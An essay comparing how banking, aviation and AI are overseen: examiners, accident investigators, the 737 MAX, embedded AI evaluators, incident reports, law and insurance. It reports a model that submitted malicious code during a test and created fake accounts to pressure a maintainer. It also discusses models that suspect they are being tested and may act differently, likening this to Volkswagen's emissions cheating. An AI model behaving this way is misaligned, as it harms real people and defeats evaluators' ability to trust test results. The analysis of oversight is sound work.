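A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit, so it cannot repay them all at once. Suppose 100 customers have deposited $1,000 each, and the bank has kept $20,000 in cash and lent $80,000. If it had to sell the loans in a hurry for half their value, it would have only $60,000. The first 60 customers in the queue would get all their money back and the other 40 would get nothing. Customers who expect everyone else to stay calm have no reason to withdraw their money, but those who expect a panic have reason to withdraw first. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed with a mathematical model in 1983 that even a sound bank can fail simply because people expect it to.

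Deposit insurance removes depositors' reason to rush to withdraw their money. The United States introduced it nationally in 1934, after about 9,000 banks had failed in four years, and only nine insured banks failed in 1934. Insurance was not the only reason for the drop, because the government had also kept many of the weakest banks closed in 1933. Central banks also act as lenders of last resort, lending to sound banks that have run short of cash.

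Customers whose deposits are insured have little reason to check what their bank does with their money, so governments employ examiners to do it. Some examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Examiners can demand almost any record, and regulators can close a bank or order it to change its practices. Regulators keep their ratings of individual banks secret, partly because publishing a bad rating could start a bank run.

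Even examiners with these powers can fail. Most deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were above the insurance limit, and in March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

### What protects airline passengers

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, a regulator has to certify the design. In the United States, that regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can demand evidence and publishes its findings, but it can only recommend changes. Under international rules, the purpose of such investigations is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

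Airlines also learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about how low they could fly. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The government then set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976 so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

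Published accident rates show whether aviation's safeguards work. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airline passengers worldwide had a one in 13.7 million chance of being killed each time they boarded a flight between 2018 and 2022, compared with one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977.

A bank's soundness depends partly on public confidence, but the safety of an aircraft and the accuracy of a chatbot's answers do not. One argument for secrecy is therefore weaker for AI and aviation than for banking. Regulators can defend keeping a bank's rating secret because publishing it could cause the bank to fail. Publishing a fault in an aircraft or an AI model may drive customers away, but it does not make the product more dangerous unless the details help someone exploit the fault.

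### The Boeing 737 MAX

The worst recent failure of certification involved the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, but some of the FAA officials assessing the aircraft did not know this, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA did much of the certification work.

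In October 2018 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for much the same reason, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, Europe the day after, and the FAA a day later. The FAA did not let the MAX fly again until November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors.

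Passengers' confidence before the crashes did not reflect the danger, since most had never heard of MCAS. Their confidence fell sharply afterwards, at least in what they told pollsters. Boeing's research in late 2019, reported by the *New York Times*, found that 40% of travellers were unwilling to fly on the MAX. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in December 2020, after hearing about the aircraft's problems, more than half of Americans said they were unlikely to fly on one. The share was lower, but still above 40%, when they were asked about flying on one after the aircraft had been back in service for six months.

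Airlines now fly well over a thousand of these aircraft, and most passengers seem to board them without protest. Ticket sales from the first months are weak evidence of confidence because the pandemic had already emptied many flights. Passengers also often do not know which aircraft type they will fly on, and may have no convenient alternative. Confidence in flying as a whole seems to have survived. In January 2024, weeks after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, AP-NORC found that 71% of Americans considered air travel safe.

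Passengers had some reason to return to the 737 MAX because aviation had safeguards beyond certification. Investigators traced both crashes to MCAS, and regulators in other countries could ground the aircraft without asking Boeing or the FAA. Even passengers who had never heard of these investigators and regulators benefited from their power to act.

### Who can see, publish and compel

AI had fewer such safeguards than money and aviation in early December 2026. The first two rows of the table show banking and aviation in the United States for comparison.

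| Safeguard | Who can see | Who can publish | Who can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examination | Examiners, who can demand almost any record | Regulators, who publish formal orders but not ratings | Regulators can order changes or close a bank |
| Air accident investigation | Investigators, who can demand evidence | Investigators | The FAA can ground an aircraft; investigators only recommend |
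| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions | METR cannot |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Staff of four organisations, within limits OpenAI sets | The assessors, subject to restrictions | The assessors cannot, but some can appeal to a board committee |
| Companies' incident reports | The company and anyone it invites | Mainly the company | No dedicated investigator can demand evidence |
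| EU duties for high-risk systems | National authorities, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Companies, which must enter many systems in a public register | Authorities will be able to impose fines or order a system off the market |
| Liability and insurance | Courts and insurers, for a particular claim or policy | Courts publish judgments; settlements often stay private | Courts can order compensation; insurers can refuse cover |

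### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that the company has started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic wants outsiders to check its claims because it cannot publish information that is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company compared the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners.

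Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. The categories include customer data and details of how Anthropic's models are built, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

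METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Readers therefore face a small-scale version of Shapiro's regress, because they know what METR concluded but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

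The comparison with bank examiners is flattering to Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR itself disclosed the social ties. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and let it use their models.

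METR has less authority over Anthropic than examiners have over a bank. A bank cannot refuse its examiners, and they can order it to change. If Anthropic shut METR out, METR could tell the public, but the embarrassment would be a weaker sanction than a legal order. However, METR can publish its conclusions, while bank examiners usually keep theirs secret. This is an advantage because an AI system's safety, unlike a bank's, does not depend on people's belief in it.

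OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its assessment in unusual detail. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks to review some of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. They can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. They can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI declined.

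The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. This committee comes closest to having a regulator's power over OpenAI because the company has authorised it to delay model releases, but it is part of the organisation that controls the company.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

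Apollo Research has a larger role. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect it. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI's limits on Apollo's access may leave it unable to answer either question. If so, a final report that found no problem would be weak evidence that there was none.

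These terms are still better than those of a year ago, when outside testers had to submit publications for OpenAI's written approval (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that nobody forced OpenAI to let the assessors in. That is to the company's credit, but it also means nobody could stop it from ending the programme.

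### Incident reports

AI companies and testers have begun to publish reports on their own failures. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted. AISI (2026) published an incident report and later an investigation into why the model did this, and Anthropic did its own analysis. Anthropic also disclosed incidents from other cybersecurity tests that month, and temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity testing of its unreleased models, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

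AISI's report on its own mistake resembles the reporting that aviation does well. But AISI was investigating its own failed test. In July METR proposed how independent researchers could investigate such cases and what access they might need, and it has since investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An air accident investigator would not need the airline's permission to investigate.

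Disclosure can also be slow or limited. The Australian government did not learn of the June breach of its Medicare portal until September. A Californian law passed in 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the public will receive only anonymised summaries.

Incident reports cannot replace an accident rate, because a rate also requires a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong. Twenty incidents would be alarming in a million tasks, but perhaps not in ten billion. Companies that search harder for failures will find more of them, and may look worse than careless competitors. NASA's reporting system reduces that problem for pilots by keeping their names secret, but AI companies have no comparable shared channel for reporting near misses.

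### Law and insurance

The EU's AI Act will require companies to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or price health insurance. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these requirements to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, companies will be able to assess their own compliance. Boeing's experience is a reason for caution about self-assessment, although the authorities will be able to inspect a system afterwards. The Act separately lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and fine the developers.

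Insurers can also impose discipline on companies that need insurance to operate. International law makes airlines liable for passengers' deaths up to a set amount, even when the airline is not at fault, and requires airlines to carry insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers announced that they would withdraw much of their cover for war and terrorism, and governments had to intervene to keep aircraft flying.

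AI companies face no such general requirement, and in 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers have few past losses on which to base prices, and one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. Specialist firms do sell cover, and the EU's new liability rules may increase demand. An insurer's refusal to cover an AI system is a warning, but the system's users may never learn of it.

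### Models that suspect a test

Engineers can bend an aircraft wing in a test rig until it breaks, and the wing's strength does not depend on whether it is being tested. An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The nearest mechanical precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which used software to detect emissions tests and reduce pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers built in this behaviour deliberately, but a model can develop the ability to detect tests without anyone intending it.

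AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as intended. Testers can therefore no longer assume that the model takes their scenarios for real life. However, the figure does not show that the model believed it was being tested, or that suspicion changed what it did. It also does not show that the model can tell tests from real use, because it might suspect a test just as often in ordinary conversations.

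If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test scenarios, that is normally good evidence that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But suppose the model suspected a test in 960 of them. In the worst case, it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, so only the other 40 scenarios count as evidence. From those 40, we can conclude with the same confidence only that it misbehaves less than about 7% of the time.

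Nobody knows how close Mythos 5.2 is to this worst case. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The company gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Developers could investigate by comparing how a model behaves before and after they suppress its suspicion that it is being tested, or make the same scenario more realistic.

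A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's July incident and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think nothing is real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this was because of improved training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

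Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. Developers can likewise monitor AI systems in real use, often with another model that reads the systems' reasoning and actions. This would give developers evidence closer to aviation's accident rates than any laboratory test can. But AISI finds that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

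### Early aviation

Defenders of AI companies can reply that the technology is young and that aviation once lacked these safeguards too. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, but the United States did not license pilots or certify aircraft nationally until after 1926. By then, crashes had killed more than 30 of the government's airmail pilots. Confidential reporting began half a century later. OpenAI released ChatGPT only four years ago, and outside evaluators already work inside two of the leading companies.

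This is a good reason not to dismiss AI companies' efforts, but it does not make confidence in AI reasonable now. The safety of flying in 2020 would have been a poor reason to board a plane in 1920. The aviation industry also had time to learn while few people flew. American airlines carried only about 6,000 passengers in 1926, whereas chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people within a few years.

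Fear of flying also helped make air travel safer. In the 1920s aircraft makers and airlines asked the American government to regulate them, partly because frightened customers stayed away. Some AI companies are also asking for regulation, and by 15 December Anthropic plans to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators. But many people already use AI despite distrusting it, so AI companies have less commercial reason than the early airlines to accept checks they cannot withdraw.
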